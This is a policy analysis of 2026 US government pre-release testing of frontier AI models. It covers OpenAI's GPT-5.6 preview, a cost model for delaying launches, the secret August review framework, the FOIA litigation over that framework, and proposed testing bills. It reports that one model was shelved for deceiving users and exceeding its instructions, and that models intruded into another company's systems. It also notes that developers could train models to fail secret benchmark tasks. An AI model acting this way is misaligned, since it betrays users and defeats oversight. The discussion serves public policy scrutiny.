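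There is a case for treating the three models alike. In its safety report, OpenAI rated all of them High for cyber risk, below its top level, Critical. Even Sol, in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. Luna also costs a fifth as much as Sol, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with it. Still, if there had been a written threshold, officials would have had to explain why Luna exceeded it when GPT-5.5 did not.

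### The dispute over permission

On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the models, and late that night OpenAI announced that they would come out on Thursday. A White House official objected to the source's description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's ban on mandatory licensing and said that all the tests and meetings were voluntary.

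OpenAI had also treated its cooperation as voluntary, but it wrote in its June announcement that the arrangement should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

The White House was right that no law required OpenAI to ask. But the official's statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with Lutnick's reported wish to know that all the relevant agencies had approved the model. Less than two weeks before that conversation, Lutnick had forced another company's models off the market, so a request from the same administration could be very difficult to refuse even if it was legally voluntary.

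If the denial was accurate and nobody had granted permission, OpenAI had no approval to point to should officials change their minds after the launch.

Critics who already saw a de facto licensing system continued to object after the episode. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

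Altman spoke more favorably of the process after the model's release, telling CNBC that it had been "very productive" and that both sides would learn from going through it for the first time. He may have meant it, since the delay was about as short as he had hoped, but he may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the officials because he had to bring his next model to them.

### When it pays to wait

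OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because it was the quickest route to a wide release. Observers inferred that the company also feared being forced to withdraw the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* pointed out that a government able to restrict a launch can also stop one, as Anthropic had discovered. A simple calculation shows how likely a forced withdrawal must be before this fear alone justifies a delay.

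Suppose a developer with a finished model can launch at once or wait for the government to test it. Measure all costs in days of the model's normal revenue, and let

- *d* be the length of the delay
- *w* be the time off the market in a forced withdrawal
- *c* be the lasting harm from a withdrawal, such as customers who never come back
- *p* be the chance of a withdrawal if the developer launches without prior testing
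- *q* be the chance of a withdrawal if it waits for the tests

Launching at once has an expected cost of *p*(*w* + *c*). Waiting costs *d* for certain, and *q*(*w* + *c*) on top of that because officials might still withdraw the model later. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*d* < (*p* − *q*)(*w* + *c*).

In the summer, GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, so *d* = 13, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so *w* = 18. Nobody knows *p*, *q* or *c*, so the values used here are only illustrative. The table gives the value that *p* must exceed for waiting to be the better choice.

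| Lasting harm (*c*) | Testing removes all risk (*q* = 0) | Some risk remains (*q* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 82% |
| 28 days of revenue | 28% | 38% |
| 72 days of revenue | 14% | 24% |

If a withdrawal did no lasting harm, a 13-day delay would make sense only for a company that thought a withdrawal was much more likely than not. If the lasting harm were worth 28 days of revenue, a chance of a little over one in four would be enough. The answer depends heavily on this lasting harm, *c*, which is also the hardest term to estimate. It could be large for a company whose customers build its model into their own products, since some of them would want a substitute ready before they relied on the model again.

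The right value of *p* changed over time. When OpenAI began its briefings, the federal government had never forced an American company to withdraw a model, so fear of a forced withdrawal cannot explain why the briefings started. By 24 June the Commerce Secretary was personally asking about GPT-5.6, and OpenAI would have had to launch against the stated wishes of two White House offices. For a company in that position, a 28% chance of some forceful response looks low.

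OpenAI could not have worked out *p* from test scores alone and had to guess at factors unrelated to benchmarks. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the company updated its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, four days before the preview, and the model rivalled Mythos but met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. OpenAI presented the update alongside other measures for security companies and researchers, which may have reassured officials. They may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic.

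The delay probably cost OpenAI less than 13 days of revenue. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing and had thought it might have to stagger the release, so it might not have launched to everyone on 26 June anyway. About 20 customers were already using the models. The Next Web argued that every week in preview gave rivals a chance to win over the business customers OpenAI wanted. That is generally true, but Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days. If the delay cost closer to 7 days of revenue, the threshold for *p* falls from 28% to 15%.

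On the other hand, *q* = 0 is too generous. Government testing before the launch of Fable 5 had not protected Anthropic. OpenAI got more than a test, because several senior officials had followed its model until launch and would have found it awkward to act surprised.

Later events suggest that GPT-5.6 was at little risk of being withdrawn after that. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that federal workers could use the GPT-5.6 models by early August, weeks after one of them had played a part in an autonomous digital attack. Such an incident would have been a much better reason to withdraw a model than Amazon's jailbreak.

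### What a standard and a deadline would change

A deadline would limit *d*, and uncertainty about *d* can matter more than its usual length. If a company sees an 80% chance that testing will take 13 days and a 20% chance that it will take 90, the expected delay is 28 days. If *p* is 50%, *q* is zero and *c* is 28, waiting saves the company an expected 23 days of revenue but loses 28, so it should launch without the test. With a 30-day limit, the expected delay falls to about 16 days and waiting becomes the better choice. A firm deadline would therefore make companies more willing to cooperate, even if the typical test took no less time.

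A published standard would mainly affect *p*, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. Without a standard, a developer might put the chance of a withdrawal at 30% for every model it makes. With one, it might estimate 2% for a model well below the limit and 90% for one well above it. If *c* is again 28 and testing removes the risk, the first model is worth delaying for less than a day and the second for up to 41 days. The public would get harmless models sooner, and the government could spend its limited testing time on the dangerous ones.

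The standard would also reduce *q*, because a company that passed would have a result to rely on. Officials could still act on new evidence, but they would need to show what had changed. The lack of an agreed standard seems to have mattered in June, when the government used export controls against Anthropic. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government might not have done so if there had been a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

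The same rules would also make a withdrawal less costly. If the standard specified what a developer had to fix, and officials had to check the repair by a set date, *w* would shrink. Customers who knew the rules could judge the risk in advance, so *c* should shrink too.

But such rules would also give companies less reason to wait for a test. If the rules cut *w* to 5 days and *c* to 8, a company could lose at most 13 days of revenue from a withdrawal, so a 13-day wait would never pay, even if a withdrawal were certain. Much of the voluntary cooperation in the summer of 2026 may have depended on companies' fear of an arbitrary and costly withdrawal. A fairer process would reduce that fear, so it would probably need to include a legal duty to wait for the test.

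### Contracts, goodwill and OpenAI's own caution

OpenAI had other reasons to please the administration, including its growing federal business. On 10 September, the company and the General Services Administration announced a multi-year agreement. Under it, government users pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 a month per person, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, according to Quartz.

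These dates fit the idea that OpenAI gave way to protect its government work, but they are weak evidence for it. The agreement extended an offer from the previous year, so OpenAI was already a federal supplier, and it would earn little at first from free licences. A government stake could be worth far more and would be a good reason to avoid a public quarrel in June, but any connection with the launch is guesswork. The calculation does leave this motive out. A company that refused a request might lose contracts and goodwill even if officials took no action against its model, so the true threshold for *p* was lower than the one in the table.

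Safety is a stronger rival explanation, because OpenAI offered it at the time. In its June announcement, OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and the large increase in the model's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release. This explanation fits the extra two weeks of testing, but not the requirement that the government approve each customer, which OpenAI criticised in the same announcement. OpenAI probably wanted some kind of phased launch for its own reasons and accepted a much tighter one because of the government.

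### Google, Meta and xAI

There is less evidence of a wider pattern of caution. By 10 July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that had put their most powerful models through the administration's new process, and Axios described other AI labs as "poised to face the same process".

Google may have had no model capable enough to hold back in early summer. OpenAI's launch tables listed two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 50.2 and 46.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability. Sol scored 58.9 and Fable 5 scored 59.9. If officials were intervening only with models at the level of Mythos, a Google launch at this stage would not have shown how willing they were to intervene. The tables included no models from Meta or xAI.

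Release dates are poor evidence of whether companies held models back, because a developer can move a launch by a few weeks without telling anyone and its talks with CAISI are private. A model that came out on time may have passed its tests early or never gone through them. The evidence that companies held models back out of fear of the government therefore comes largely from OpenAI's conduct in June, when the government had asked it to hold a model back.

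### Delays that companies put down to their own tests

In the autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays, citing safety reasons and no government request. An early example was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. The company had paused it in about early August because it triggered internal safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI had opposed government-approved customer lists as a permanent practice, but it evidently did not object to staged releases.

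On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

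Fear of a forced withdrawal does little to explain this decision. The federal review covered only hacking ability, so it might well have missed that a model deceived its users and exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that people had expected the model to be especially good at handling tasks without human help. Customers could hardly leave a model to work alone if it ignored the limits of its task. The cancellation also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models that same month and had other new products to sell. These commercial reasons don't make the safety findings less real, but they mean the case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would shelve a model it badly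 needed.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Several reports wrongly described this as a six-week delay to a release. Dario Amodei said that the time would go towards better security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

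Amodei also disclosed a separate pause. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new frontier models because it found its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

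Concern about having to withdraw a model may still help explain the release pause. Better classifiers would protect the public and also make a second shutdown like the one in June less likely. Amodei gave only the first reason, so the second is an inference, though an easy one to draw. The same concern does not readily explain the training delay, because a model that does not yet exist cannot be withdrawn, and the delay slowed Anthropic without removing any immediate threat from the government.

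Observers suggested other pressures. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) noted that the announcement came as Anthropic's relations with people who work on AI safety were worsening. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Johnson pointed to the midterm elections earlier in the month, in which many voters had turned against the AI industry.

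*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different account of Anthropic's motives. It presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that the company wanted Congress to adopt for everyone. The strategy was to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers would push other developers to copy them. This is compatible with the pressures that the reporters described, since a reputation for safety is valuable partly because of critics and voters.

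Of the possible motives, the share sale is the easiest to check against the dates. A company about to go public has an unusually large *c*, because a forced withdrawal could lower the value of the whole business, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful before its shares began trading on 19 November. But it announced the training delay 11 days later, when it had already raised $81 billion, so the delay cannot have been meant to reassure buyers in the offering. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as bad news, though the company could have waited until it had the money for fear that they would. One day's trading is a noisy measure, but the rise gives little support to the idea that investors must lose confidence in a developer that delays for safety.

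## The August 2026 framework: finalised but not published

When OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, it hoped for a "repeatable process" for later models. The voluntary framework that Trump's executive order required was supposed to provide one. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has kept the text secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a closed meeting on 4 August and from a lawsuit over the records.

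### The meeting on 4 August

The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff presented the resulting framework to a larger group. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present.

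Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Five weeks later, the companies were essentially relying on memory, Axios reported. This makes the rules hard to use, because a company planning a launch needs to check the exact wording, and one that disagrees with officials needs to quote it. The companies that edited the draft had a text to work from, but they would have to remember what had changed since.

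Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that only big companies have read the rules. For now the harm to smaller companies is probably limited, because most of them have no model near the frontier. The harm would be greater for a start-up about to finish its first such model, because it would have to follow rules that it had never seen and that its rivals had helped to edit.

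Some people who attended were unsure whether they had seen a final version, and they discussed holding another event. The copy the government later identified in court is dated 31 July, which supports the White House's claim that it met the 1 August deadline. But in September an official told Axios that the White House was still working with industry on "implementation".

The government has not published a list of the companies that joined. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. All six reportedly sent representatives to the meeting, but attendance does not commit a company to submitting a model. Nvidia, for instance, is mainly a chip maker and campaigns for open models, which the framework does not cover.

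### Closed models only

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the government's message to companies as "you know when you are making a frontier model". That may be true of a flagship such as Mythos 5, but it would not have settled whether Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, was covered. Luna did worse than an older public model on most of OpenAI's cyber tests and still had to wait.

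The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and an explicit clause prevents it from being read as restricting them after release. Leaving them out is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its filters, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

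The administration had other reasons for leaving open models out. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in Las Vegas in August that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The strongest open models come from China, and a voluntary American review could not reach them. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

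This is a good reason not to expect the framework to control Chinese models, but it hardly justifies exempting American developers, who do care about the government's goodwill. Officials seem to have seen the problem. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that they told executives on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models.

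### A model's path through the review

At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This would help testers, who would examine nearly the same product customers will get and would not spend time on a version the developer is about to change. But a company that learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it and a strong reason to dispute the result.

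The leaked security rules are stricter than the rest. During the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. These rules address the companies' fear that a government leak could expose their most valuable product.

Several officials would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. The executive order has the NSA director decide which models are covered but leaves the rest of the work to be divided among agencies. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading jointly and that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge. In September, Axios' sources still did not know how a company was supposed to approach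 the government or who would review its model.

Even less is known about how a model's review ends. Under the order, the developer's trusted partners get the model next, but no leak describes a report, decision or letter that concludes the government's role. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing models with other governments as unresolved. Britain has a particular interest in the answer because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before launch.

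The final text also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before release. By August, OpenAI had confirmed that its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. A review that begins shortly before launch could miss such incidents, because a model can do damage earlier, during the developer's own tests.

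### The NSA and "all the models"

At an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations were under way with frontier developers, but did not name them or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a version inside a government network, or use it to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires a review before the model's release. Kosiba also discussed the NSA's own use of the technology, and a presidential memorandum in June had directed intelligence agencies to get the best models quickly, so the remark was probably about much more than pre-release testing.

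The NSA therefore both judges how dangerous a new model would be in an attacker's hands and wants to use the model itself. Defense One relays a New York Times report that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency with that experience should be a very good judge of cyber ability. But it could also gain from having a model for longer than anyone else, because American spies can no longer use a flaw once a trusted partner has repaired it.

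A written limit on what the NSA may do with a model during the 30 days would do much to settle this. The order calls for rules on the government's use of the models, so the framework may well include one. Developers who attended the meeting may know whether it does, but their customers abroad do not.

### The lawsuit over the records

Three days after the meeting, the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control arm. The group also asked who was taking part, what legal authority the government relied on, and on what terms companies joined GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

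The group asked for fast treatment. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a search by 15 September and an answer by the end of the month.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the information would be of little use later, because California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and a cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE depended on was due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) adds that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. Investors would want to know the rules under which the government might delay a product.

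Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Five Democratic senators had written before the August meeting to ask what standards officials used to evaluate models, and why they had imposed export controls on Anthropic. According to 高, the senators wanted clear and open rules instead of instructions that kept changing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had complained in June about the halt to CAISI's public reports.

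By 15 September the government had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey redactions. The names of two officials were readable: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. The order had already given the science adviser a part in the framework, so the public learned almost nothing from the release. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also said she expected to agree on a schedule for further releases soon.

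The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the cyber director's office, responding for all four agencies, said it would release nothing more of what the group had requested. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as coming despite the agreement. But if the agreement covered only a schedule, the government could keep to it and still claim that every record was exempt.

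The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives its legal reason. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog report on the letter, summarises the 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
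| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 covers records that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the president.

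The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. When Axios asked why it would not publish the framework, an official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". This strongly implies that the text was unclassified at the time, and officials then showed it to a room full of company staff. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely, but a judge would probably want an explanation in either case.

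The other two grounds for withholding the framework have weaknesses too. The 2015 Act shields cyber-threat information that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious how that covers rules that officials wrote. Under Exemption 5, courts have generally protected drafts and advice but not rules an agency has already adopted, although the protection for presidential communications can go further. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims.

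The government offered only one record on its legal authority, the draft order of 24 May, which it wrote three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. This suggests that either no agency prepared a separate legal analysis of the finished framework or the search missed it. A system that decides which customers can have a product would need such an analysis, though a purely voluntary arrangement might not.

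### Signs that officials are using it

Protect Democracy asserted in its September motion that new models were already moving through the review, though Defense One had noted in August that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, but the announcement came ten days before the date on the final framework.

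The best evidence is the 28 messages. Bot Mutiny describes them as emails to AI labs, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest are from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began. The Commerce letter may be the one of 26 June in which Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. The framework did not exist yet, so these early messages can't have followed it.

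The last message is from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners nearly seven weeks after the framework's date. The timing fits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in phases on 3 September. But Bot Mutiny's summary does not identify any model or company, and no developer is known to have said that a particular release went through the framework.

The messages also show how officials choose trusted partners. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. Evidently, the developer proposes its own customers and officials approve some or all of them. This matches OpenAI's account of its June preview but fits poorly with the White House's July statement that decisions about the scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

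This method also limits who can benefit. A large bank that already buys from OpenAI could easily get onto a list, but a water utility or rural hospital with no such contract would need someone else to nominate it. Such utilities and hospitals are among the organisations the executive order was meant to help.

At the end of September the administration made a separate, public agreement with developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement focuses on independent audits and the companies' internal controls. It may improve how developers behave, but it does not explain how the federal review works.

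### Is it a formal process?

A formal process needs written, binding rules. The framework is written but voluntary, so it is not a formal process. It could still be a useful model for a binding system if it answered the seven questions that any such system must settle. The table shows how fully it answers them, based on the order and the leaks.

| Question | Answer | What outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
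| Which models? | Secret | Closed models only, above a classified threshold |
| Who tests? | Absent | The NSA director designates models, but no one office runs the review |
| With what access? | Secret | Some storage and logging rules have leaked, but not whether testers get a version without safeguards |
| Against what standard? | Secret | The cyber benchmarks are classified |
| By when? | Known | Up to 30 days of government access, though other stages have no public limit |
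| With what consequence? | Absent | The order gives officials no power to stop a release |
| With what appeal? | Absent | The order creates no appeal, and no leak mentions one |

The "absent" answers are less certain than the others, because the seven pages might include something nobody has mentioned, such as a complaints procedure. The evidence is better on the question of who tests, because people in the companies that had seen the final text still did not know.

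The lack of an appeal matters even in a voluntary scheme. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't stop the NSA from labelling it a "covered frontier model" based on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The label carries no penalty under the order, but officials considering another export-control letter would surely take it into account, and a cautious customer might too.

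Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, drew a similar conclusion from the August meeting. He wrote that the United States still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, TechCentral.ie reported. The leading developers face the same risk of sudden intervention as before. The framework might reduce that risk, but the developers cannot keep a copy of it.

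### What needs to be secret

There are sound reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, models could learn the answers in training, as with any public benchmark. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could instead train its model to fail those particular tasks, which would lower the score without making the model much safer. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and considers most useful.

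The government also has a reasonable case for withholding some names. An organisation that holds an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is an obvious target for thieves, and companies don't like to show their customer lists to competitors. In its October letter, the government went much further and said that releasing the withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part safe to publish.

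That is difficult to believe of all seven pages of the framework, since at least some of them presumably repeat terms already in the order, such as the 30-day limit. Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that nothing in it implies the framework should be secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

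Officials could publish the procedure without revealing the tests. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing where a company sends its request, how many days the NSA has to reply, or which official hears complaints. The government could also safely publish its criteria for trusted partners, for example that it gives priority to hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used software, while keeping the list of those it chose confidential. Anthropic went further in April and named 11 of the outside companies that were getting Mythos Preview.

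The threshold is the hardest case. An exact score would mean little to anyone who had not seen the test and could encourage developers to aim just below it. The government could instead describe the threshold in words, for instance as the ability to build a complete attack on an up-to-date browser without human help. Developers could test for that ability themselves months before a launch. A foreign government would learn roughly what worries the NSA, but it could already guess that from the events of June.

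## Bills that would make testing mandatory

The August framework is not legally binding, and a president would need a statute to make it so. By December 2026, members of Congress and one AI company had written several bills that would require outside testing or auditing, but Congress had passed none of them. The bills differ most on who could stop a model and how much proof they would need.

### Amodei's aviation model

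In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The essay appeared two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Under the proposal, models would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

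Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for measures such as chip export controls and transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Mythos Preview had since made the form of the hacking risks clear, and Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon.

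The plan would make testing mandatory for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A qualified third party would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model only because of one of these risks, and they would have to take the third party's assessment into account. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism.

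Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers lawmakers a choice of penalties, from fines to limits on models already in use, and several ways to restrain the agency. One option would require the agency to go to court before imposing a restriction. In an emergency, the agency could impose the restriction first, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

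The framework also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding tester. The government could rate the testers and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

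### The draft that Anthropic circulated

By the autumn, Anthropic had given a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as the June ideas translated into legislative language. The draft was much weaker than the June framework in several respects.

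The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to prove all this in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

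Private evaluators would check the models. They would register with Commerce but need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

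Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected their main complaints:

- Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but that nothing told it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
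- Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. The draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Bullock's complaint is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic had described the same danger four months earlier and suggested remedies that the draft left out. Calvin's is a little weaker, because the government would already have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that when weighing the harms. But the court would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so a judge with no technical training would have to determine what a jailbreak could do.

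Hashim thought Anthropic's draft handled company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research better than the main rival bill. The draft's caution about government power is easy to understand, since Anthropic had lost its two best models because of a letter. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, was more critical, saying that Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it feared a government that couldn't enforce rules against everyone.

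Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, which Cimino said was "not precise enough". He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other issues, and added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that the omissions matter because a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for. The state-law wording also matters because Anthropic had helped to pass the main laws at stake: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

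### The FRONTIER Act

Safety advocates preferred the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order, and sorts their developers into three tiers. Developers in the upper two tiers must also meet the duties of the tier below.

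| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
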